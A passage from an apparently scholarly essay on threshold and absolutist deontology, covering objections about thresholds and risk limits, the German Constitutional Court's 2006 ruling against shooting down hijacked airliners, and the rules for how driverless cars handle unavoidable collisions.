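Alexander's best-known objection is that thresholds make it worthwhile to put extra people in danger. Suppose the threshold for killing an innocent person is 1,000 lives, and a bomb is about to destroy a village of 999 people. Janik can stop the bomb only by killing an innocent stranger to get the detonator. Because the threshold has not been met, Janik may not kill the stranger, and all 999 will die. If someone brought one more person into the village, Janik would be allowed to kill the stranger and could save all 1,000.

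Then Janik notices a hiker just outside the range of the blast. If he drags her into the village, 1,000 lives will be at risk, and he will be permitted to kill the stranger. The hiker and the villagers will survive, and only the stranger will die. By endangering somebody only to raise the total, Janik seems to have made the killing permissible.

A threshold deontologist can refuse to count anyone whom the agent endangered to reach the threshold. She can also say that Janik has no right to drag the hiker anywhere. This deals with the trick, but the hiker might wander into the village by herself. Whether the stranger lives would then depend on which path the hiker took, although she has nothing to do with him.

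Any exact threshold is open to the charge of arbitrariness, since it is hard to say why it should be 1,000 lives and not 900 or 2,000. An act consequentialist also has a threshold, since she will kill one person to save two but not to save one. But she can explain it, because two deaths are worse than one. Alexander complains that deontologists have no such explanation and add thresholds only to escape counterexamples.

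Moore (2018) replies in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* that the more stringent obligation prevails both below and above the threshold. Janik's obligation not to kill is more stringent than his obligation to prevent deaths when five lives are at stake, but less stringent when a million are. At 1,000, the obligation to prevent deaths begins to outweigh the other, much as one of Ross's duties can outweigh another, and Janik follows the same moral theory throughout.

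This is a good answer to the charge that thresholds are an afterthought, but it doesn't explain why the threshold falls where it does. Moore accepts that a defender has to explain what makes one obligation more stringent than another without assuming the answer.

One could reply that there is no exact number, just as no exact number of grains makes a heap. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* (2025) considers the similar problem of how much of some property a being needs before it matters morally. The paper rejects the reply that such thresholds are merely vague and argues that crossing one makes a moderate rather than a radical difference.

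A deontologist could borrow this idea. If killing the stranger is only slightly wrong when it saves 999 people, and only just permissible when it saves 1,000, the hiker's arrival makes little moral difference. Martin Peterson defends a related view, on which both consequences and deontological concerns make acts right or wrong, and rightness comes in degrees. Seidel (2026) examines Peterson's view in *How to make progress in moral theory*.

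If wrongness comes in degrees, an act no longer jumps suddenly from gravely wrong to innocent. But Janik must still either kill the stranger or not. If a theory implies that his choice makes little moral difference when about 1,000 lives are at stake, the stranger could reasonably object that it matters a great deal to him.

### Consequentialism with weights

Another charge is that threshold deontology is really a form of consequentialism. Suppose we count a killing that you commit as equal to 1,000 ordinary deaths, and allow you to kill whenever doing so prevents at least that much harm. You may not kill one person to save five, or 999, but you may to save 1,000. A threshold of 1,000 lives gives the same verdicts. Smaller weights for lying and stealing produce a sliding threshold.

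The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites 1982 work by the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen for this equivalence. The extra weight has to apply to what you yourself do now. Otherwise, the theory would require you to push one man to prevent five other pushes.

Defenders reply that two theories can agree about every case and still give different reasons. Johnson uses Thomson's distinction between infringing a constraint, which means acting against it, and violating it, which means doing so impermissibly. For an absolutist, every infringement is a violation. Johnson thinks Janik infringes the constraint without violating it, so the constraint still applies to him past the threshold.

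She supports this by comparing two people who each save a net 10,000 lives. Claudia, a rich entrepreneur, gives a million dollars to a charity to save 10,000 people. Janik kills a stranger to save 10,001. We would admire Claudia if she gave the money gladly and without hesitation, but we would worry about Janik if he killed in the same spirit.

Johnson thinks Janik should feel what the philosopher Stephen de Wijze calls "tragic-remorse", a mixture of guilt and anguish, with some pride, about a terrible act that was morally necessary. Janik may also owe some kind of reparation. This is her answer to Alexander's complaint that threshold deontologists treat people as "expendable resources" once the threshold is reached. Janik acknowledges through his remorse that he has compromised somebody's dignity, which Claudia has not done.

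The comparison shows that there is more to Janik's situation than the number of lives saved, but it separates the theories less well. A consequentialist can also approve of remorse, since people who kill without it are dangerous. The theories differ instead in how they treat the stranger. For Johnson, the thousands of deaths override the stranger's claim against Janik, while for the consequentialist the stranger's death is one item in a total, even if a heavily weighted one.

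This difference may not matter to someone who only wants to know what to do, because the weighted theory still forbids pushing the man off the footbridge to save five. That is the verdict most people wanted a deontologist to defend.

### Two skiers

Janik knows that the stranger is innocent and that the killing will work. But as Fried pointed out, most harm comes from acts that are only risky. This causes a separate problem for absolutists, who have to say how likely an act must be to break a rule before the rule forbids it.

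Huemer considers three answers. If any chance at all is enough, the rule forbids almost everything. If the rule applies only when the agent is certain, it hardly ever applies. That leaves a limit somewhere in between, such as a 10 per cent chance.

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) raised a difficulty for limits of this kind, using an example that Tarsney retells in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers are coming down a mountain on different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people. You can stop a skier only by shooting him. Your moral theory lets you shoot a skier who is trying to kill people, but never one who doesn't know he will cause an avalanche, and you aren't sure which kind each skier is.

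Suppose the limit is 10 per cent, and each skier has an 8 per cent chance of being innocent, independently of the other. The chance that both are guilty is 0.92 × 0.92, or about 84.6 per cent, so the chance that at least one is innocent is about 15.4 per cent.

| What you do | Chance of killing an innocent person | With a limit of 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot the skier on the left | 8% | Permitted |
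| Shoot the skier on the right | 8% | Permitted |
| Shoot both | 15.4% | Forbidden |

You may shoot either skier whether or not you shoot the other, but you may not shoot both.

One could apply the limit to everything a person does, so that shooting one skier uses up most of the risk she may take. Huemer objects that this would force the courts to close. Anscombe held that it is always wrong to punish someone you know to be innocent. Even if judges convicted only when the chance of innocence was as low as 0.01 per cent, the chance that they had punished at least one innocent person would pass 10 per cent after 1,054 convictions. If each juror had a separate allowance instead, the proof needed to convict a defendant would depend on which trials the jurors had sat on before.

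Another idea is to limit the risk to each *individual*. Neither skier has more than an 8 per cent chance of being an innocent victim, so you may shoot both. Huemer tests this with a soldier, Joe, who can end a just war in any of three ways:

- He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent non-combatant.
- He can bomb a building with 500 people in it, who have a 10 per cent chance of all being innocent non-combatants.
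- He can let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people.

If the limit is 10 per cent for each person, Joe may bomb the building or destroy a city, but he may not shoot the brother. This is absurd, because destroying a city is certain to kill a million innocent people.

### One choice at a time

Tarsney offers the absolutist a better reply, which is to judge each choice by itself. A deontologist already thinks you must not tell a lie now to avoid telling five later, so she doesn't add up violations across your life. She can say that you may shoot each skier, and that there is no further question of whether you may shoot both. This holds even if you can kill both with one bullet, because you still decide separately about each.

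But suppose you must either kill both skiers with one bullet or leave both alone. Now you have only one choice, with a 15.4 per cent risk, so you may not shoot. The same shot would have been permissible if you had also been able to shoot just one of them. Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive, but thinks any absolutist has to accept something at least as strange.

Tarsney also answers the charge that a limit on risk must be arbitrary. Suppose you can't remember whether you promised to help a friend paint her house this afternoon, and you would rather watch a game. For an absolutist, keeping a promise is better than anything else you could do and breaking one is worse. If you made no promise, watching the game is better than painting.

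If there is a 50 per cent chance that you promised to paint, painting gives you an even chance of the best result, and otherwise you only miss a game. Going to the game gives you an even chance of the worst result. Whatever result you hope for, painting is at least as likely as going to the game to give you one that good. This is no longer true if the chance that you promised is 49 per cent, because going to the game then has a 51 per cent chance of a result at least as good as an innocent afternoon there, and painting has only a 49 per cent chance.

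This gives deontologists a reason to set the limit at 50 per cent in simple cases like this one. But 50 per cent is far too high for serious wrongs, since a judge should not convict someone who has a 49 per cent chance of being innocent. Tarsney replies that 50 per cent is only an upper limit for deontologists, and that other principles might require more caution.

### From small risks to certain deaths

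Tarsney's strongest argument against absolutism begins with a risk that almost everybody would accept. Suppose it is permissible to take a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten people. Then it seems that a thousand people in different places may each do the same. Together they would be almost certain to kill somebody, and on average they would kill ten and save 10,000.

If a thousand people may do this, one person may presumably do it a thousand times in her life. It shouldn't matter whether she does it all at once, or with a single button, or whether the button gives her only one choice. It also shouldn't matter whether she learns that exactly ten innocent people will die, or learns their names. But then she may knowingly kill ten innocent people to save 10,000, which an absolutist says is never permissible.

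Each step is small, but the absolutist has to reject one of them. Tarsney thinks the least bad step to reject is the one that combines a thousand choices into one. Rejecting it relies on the same distinction between many choices and one that caused trouble with the skiers, and that seems a weak basis for letting 10,000 people die.

A threshold deontologist can accept the conclusion, because it involves saving 1,000 people for each one killed. She can also avoid the problem with the skiers by giving weights to rule violations. Huemer proposes multiplying the weight of breaking a rule by the probability of breaking it. If killing an innocent person counts as 1,000 deaths, an 8 per cent risk of doing so counts as 80. That is more than the ten lives you would save by shooting a skier, so you may not shoot either of them. If the risk were 0.5 per cent, it would count as five deaths for each skier,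 and you could shoot both, since the total of ten is less than the 20 lives you would save.

In *In Dubious Battle*, Seth Lazar also rejects probability thresholds and fits the ethics of killing into a broader theory of decisions under uncertainty. Tarsney objects that a weighted approach gives up most of what was distinctive about deontology. The approach does bring deontology closer to the weighted consequentialism that critics had always said it was.

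Even so, this seems easier to accept than the problems with the other views. The absolutist has to let a million people die for the sake of one, and still needs a limit on risk that treats nearly identical shots differently. A threshold deontologist without weights can save the million but has the same problem with risk. The act consequentialist avoids both problems, but has to push the man off the footbridge to save five.

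The weighted theory protects the man on the footbridge and lets Janik disarm the bombs. Its defender must admit that she can't derive the number 1,000 from anything more basic, and that an innocent person's claim not to be killed has a limit. But a limited claim can still be worth having, and Woollard thinks our claim to our own bodies is such a claim.

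## The hijacked airliner: the rule against using people in German law

In January 2005 Germany passed an Aviation Security Act that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner if the hijackers meant to crash it into people on the ground. A minister who gave the order would kill innocent passengers to save other people, much as the bystander in Switch kills the workman. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* struck this power down, partly on the ground that the state would be killing the passengers "as a means to save others". This sounds like the means principle, though it isn't obvious that the principle applies, because the passengers' bodies do nothing to stop the plane.

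Parliament had in mind the attacks of 11 September 2001 and an incident in Frankfurt in January 2003. An armed man seized a light aircraft, circled over the city's banking district and threatened to fly into the European Central Bank unless he could make a call to the United States. The police evacuated the city centre. The man turned out to be confused and acting alone, and he landed once the authorities had met his demands.

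The Act made shooting down a plane a last resort. The air force first had to monitor the plane and try to warn and reroute it. It could then force the plane off course or fire warning shots. If none of this would work, and the circumstances showed that somebody meant to use the plane to kill people, the defence minister could order pilots to shoot it down. Six people who often flew challenged the law, complaining that it let the state deliberately kill the victims of a crime.

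### Mere objects

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, allows Parliament to limit the right to life by statute, but it makes dignity inviolable, so Parliament may not limit dignity for the sake of another goal. The complainants therefore had a much stronger case if shooting down the plane would violate the passengers' dignity as well as end their lives.

The Federal Constitutional Court held that shooting down the airliner would violate the passengers' human dignity. It relied on the object formula, under which the state must not treat a person as a mere object of its action. The hijackers already treat the passengers as objects, and the court thought that a government that shot them down would do the same. The passengers can do nothing to avert the attack. If the state decides on its own that they will die for the sake of others, it denies them the value that every human being has.

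The court held that shooting down a plane with only attackers aboard, by contrast, would not violate their dignity. They created the danger, and they can end it at any time by turning away or landing. Holding people responsible for their choices treats them as subjects, not as objects. But the court voided the power even for this case, because the Basic Law did not let the federal government use military weapons to prevent such a disaster, and parliament therefore had no authority to pass the provision.

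The court accepted that the state also has a duty to protect the people on the ground, but said that the state has wide discretion in how it does so and may use only constitutional means. The passengers have a claim to protection too, and if the state shot down the plane, it would be killing them itself, which goes beyond failing to protect them.

This is very close to Foot's view that the duty not to kill is stricter than the duty to save. The court needs a distinction like this because the people in a stadium below are as helpless as the passengers. If leaving people to die for the sake of others also meant treating them as objects, the government would treat someone as an object whether or not it shot down the plane.

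### Does the minister use the passengers?

On a strict reading of the means principle, a minister who orders the hijacked airliner shot down does not use its passengers. The missile would work just as well if they were not aboard, and the minister would be glad if they weren't. Kahn quotes Kerstein's remark that the means principle has "no implications" for Switch, and by the same reasoning it has none for the airliner.

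Even if the minister intends the passengers' deaths, it wouldn't follow that he uses them, since their deaths don't protect anyone. One could argue that he must intend the deaths, and not merely foresee them, because blowing up a full airliner is so close to killing the people in it.

The strict reading also can't explain why the attackers' position differs from the passengers'. The minister doesn't need the attackers' bodies either, and they would die in the same explosion. The attackers differ because they are responsible for the danger and could stop it.

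The court therefore needed a wider idea of dignity, under which a government can treat a man as an object even if it has no use for him, by disposing of his life as if he had no rights against it. The Federal Constitutional Court says such treatment calls into question a person's "quality as a conscious subject" or "status as a legal subject". That is closer to Kant's requirement to treat people as ends than to his ban on using them merely as means. Schmidt similarly said that the bystander in Switch fails to respect the workman even though she doesn't use him.

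The court's argument, like hers, is open to a charge of circularity. A defender of the Act could say that the minister gives every passenger's life its full weight and finds that there are more lives on the ground. The court would have to reply that the state may not weigh innocent people's lives in this way at all. That may be true, but it is the constraint against killing the innocent that the argument is meant to justify, and calling the passengers "objects" does little to support it.

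The wider idea also seems to condemn pulling the lever. The workman is as helpless as the passengers, and the bystander decides on her own that he will die for the sake of others. Someone who wanted to permit pulling the lever but forbid firing the missile could appeal to Thomson's exemption for redirected threats, because the bystander turns an existing danger onto the workman, whereas the minister sends a new one at the passengers. An objection is that the workman is safe until the bystander acts, while the hijacked plane is already carrying the passengers to their deaths.

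The court left it to criminal law to decide whether someone who shot down an airliner would have to go to prison. German lawyers had discussed similar cases long before Foot. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, recounts one that Hans Welzel published in 1951. A freight car breaks loose on a mountain track and races towards a passenger train standing in a station. A railway official switches it onto a siding, where it kills three workers, as he expected. Welzel argued that the official was not culpable.

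Under German law, a killing can thus be unlawful even though the person who did it is excused. Kant thought much the same about the drowning man who pushes another off the plank. A court could likewise excuse a pilot or a minister after the event. But the Aviation Security Act declared the killing lawful in advance, which the Constitutional Court said parliament may not do.

### People who will die anyway

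The best objection to the judgment is that the passengers will die within minutes whether or not the air force shoots. If it holds its fire, everyone in the building the hijackers hit will die too. Shooting the plane down would shorten each passenger's life by only a few minutes and could save thousands of people.

The Federal Constitutional Court replied that the constitution protects a person's life and dignity equally, however long he has left to live. It also replied that nobody on the ground can be sure the passengers are doomed, so the minister would usually be acting on a suspicion. On 11 September, one of the four hijacked planes crashed in Pennsylvania, possibly because passengers had intervened. A pilots' association told the court that fighter pilots get only vague information about events aboard a hijacked plane, even in ideal weather. An organisation of cabin crew added that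 the situation could change within seconds, and that the channels carrying messages from the cabin to the ground often fail.

These doubts, like those about torturing a prisoner to find a bomb, are reasons against the law, but not against shooting down the airliner when the minister knows the facts. The court also did not base its conclusion on them. It called a law authorising such killings inconceivable "especially" when there was so much uncertainty, which implies that the Act would have been unconstitutional even if the facts were certain.

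The reply about equal protection is right but incomplete. A surgeon may not cut up a man for his organs, even if the man has only an hour to live. But the objection can rest on how little the passengers lose from the shot, without assuming that a short remaining life is worth less. Sven in Graham's example likewise loses almost nothing if Chang shoots him, because the sheriff is about to execute him anyway. Many people who would spare the workman would let Chang shoot.

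To answer this version, the court would have to say a person's claim not to be killed protects more than the time he has left. Quinn's argument that each person must have a say over his own body could support that. On that view, the passengers' last few minutes belong to them, and the government may not take those minutes even to save a stadium full of people. A reader who finds this hard to accept has good reason to doubt that the rule is absolute.

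The court rejected other arguments for the Act more easily. Some defenders claimed that people who board a plane consent to the air force shooting it down if hijackers seize it, which the court called "an entirely preposterous fiction". Others said that the passengers had become part of the weapon. The court answered that this treats people as part of a thing and so denies their humanity outright.

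The court also left open the argument that citizens must give up their lives if this is the only way to save the community from destruction. It said it did not need to decide whether such a duty exists, because the Act dealt with crimes and accidents, not with attacks that threaten the existence of the state. It also confined its ruling to deployments outside war. The judgment is therefore less absolute than "let justice be done, though the world perish", and a threshold deontologist could accept it while still holding that a great enough catastrophe would justify shooting down the airliner.

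### A rule for driverless cars

An automated car that can no longer stop may have to hit either one person or several, and engineers can decide beforehand what it will do. In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed an Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, chaired by a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. Its report of June 2017 cites the airliner judgment and extends the reasoning to cars. The commission did not allow victims to be "offset" against one another, so a car may not sacrifice one person to save several others. It also held that people who create the risks of traffic, such as those riding in the car, must not sacrifice people who have no part in creating them.

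Yet the commission also said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", because nobody knows beforehand who the victims will be. If a program lowers every road user's risk equally, it is in the interest of everyone, including the people it will eventually kill. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which makes everybody safer but harms a few people nobody could have identified in advance.

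This is Thomson's argument about the six workers and their lottery, and it again justifies too much. When parliament passed the Aviation Security Act, nobody knew who would be aboard a hijacked plane or underneath one. People who sometimes fly and sometimes work in tall buildings might all have been safer with the Act than without it. If ignorance of the victims' identities justifies the program, it seems to justify the Act as well.

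The requirement that the program lower everyone's risk *equally* is also hard to meet. Someone who usually cycles alone will more often be on the side with fewer people than a child who walks to school in a group. A program that always spares the larger number would therefore help the child more than the cyclist, and might even put the cyclist in greater danger.

Kirchmair offers a better way to distinguish cars from the airliner. Shooting down a plane is almost certain to kill the people in it, whereas a car's software can rarely predict who will die in a collision, or whether anyone will. A program that steers away from a crowd is usually comparing chances of harm rather than lives. Deontologists already have to permit some comparisons of this kind in ordinary driving. But the distinction doesn't settle what a car should do when it is nearly certain to kill someone whichever way it steers.

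The Ethics Commission could not agree about that. It said that a different decision might be right if several people were already in immediate danger and the only aim was to save as many as possible, and it recommended further study. This exception would be hard to reconcile with the airliner judgment, since the passengers and the people on the ground are all already in immediate danger.

Parliament avoided the dispute when it passed the Autonomous Driving Act of 2021, which, according to Kirchmair, includes most of the commission's rules for accidents but not the most controversial one.

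| What the commission recommended in 2017 | In the 2021 Act? |
|---|---|
| Avoid and reduce harm | Yes |
| Put human life before animals and property | Yes |
| Do not choose between people by age, sex or other personal features | Yes |
| Do not offset victims against one another | No |

The Act doesn't require cars to save the greater number either. A 2022 decree adds that a car must not put its occupants' lives ahead of other people's, but manufacturers still have a lot of freedom. The question is no longer hypothetical, since the Bundestag's research service reported in 2026 that cars that can drive without human help are allowed to operate in individually approved areas of Germany.

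### Two Kantian programmers

Schmidt thinks a programmer is in the same position as the bystander at the lever. The programmer didn't start the car or steer it into danger, and she considers it irrelevant that he decides long before the accident. She holds that Kant would forbid the bystander to turn the trolley, so a Kantian programmer may not program a car to swerve away from five people into one.

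If Schmidt is right about timing, the ethics commission's comparison with vaccination fails, because it depends on the programmer deciding before anyone is in danger. But her own comparison is imperfect. The bystander can leave the lever alone, while a car steers constantly and has to turn on a bend just to stay in its lane, so it isn't always clear which of two paths counts as leaving things as they are.

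The philosopher Ava Thomas Wright uses Kant's political philosophy to reach a different result. On Wright's reading, Kant thought that people will reasonably disagree about their rights and that nobody has natural authority to settle the matter for everyone else. Only public laws that everyone could consent to can settle it. Wright concludes that a machine should obey legitimate law before any private moral theory or the majority's preferences in a survey. A robot on the footbridge must not push the man, because the law already gives him a right not to be killed to save others.

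Wright finds the case of a self-driving trolley harder. The manufacturer would probably be liable for battery if it programmed the trolley to turn and kill the one, and for a defective design if it let the trolley run into the five. When legal duties conflict like this and no principle of justice settles the conflict, Wright would allow the machine to be programmed to follow an ethical principle such as minimising harm, so the trolley may turn.

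In Germany, this would depend on how the courts fill the gap in the 2021 Act. Kirchmair reports that most German legal scholars read the guarantee of dignity as a strict ban on offsetting lives. If the courts agree, the law will already have settled the conflict, and Wright's car will have to comply with the ban even if more people die.
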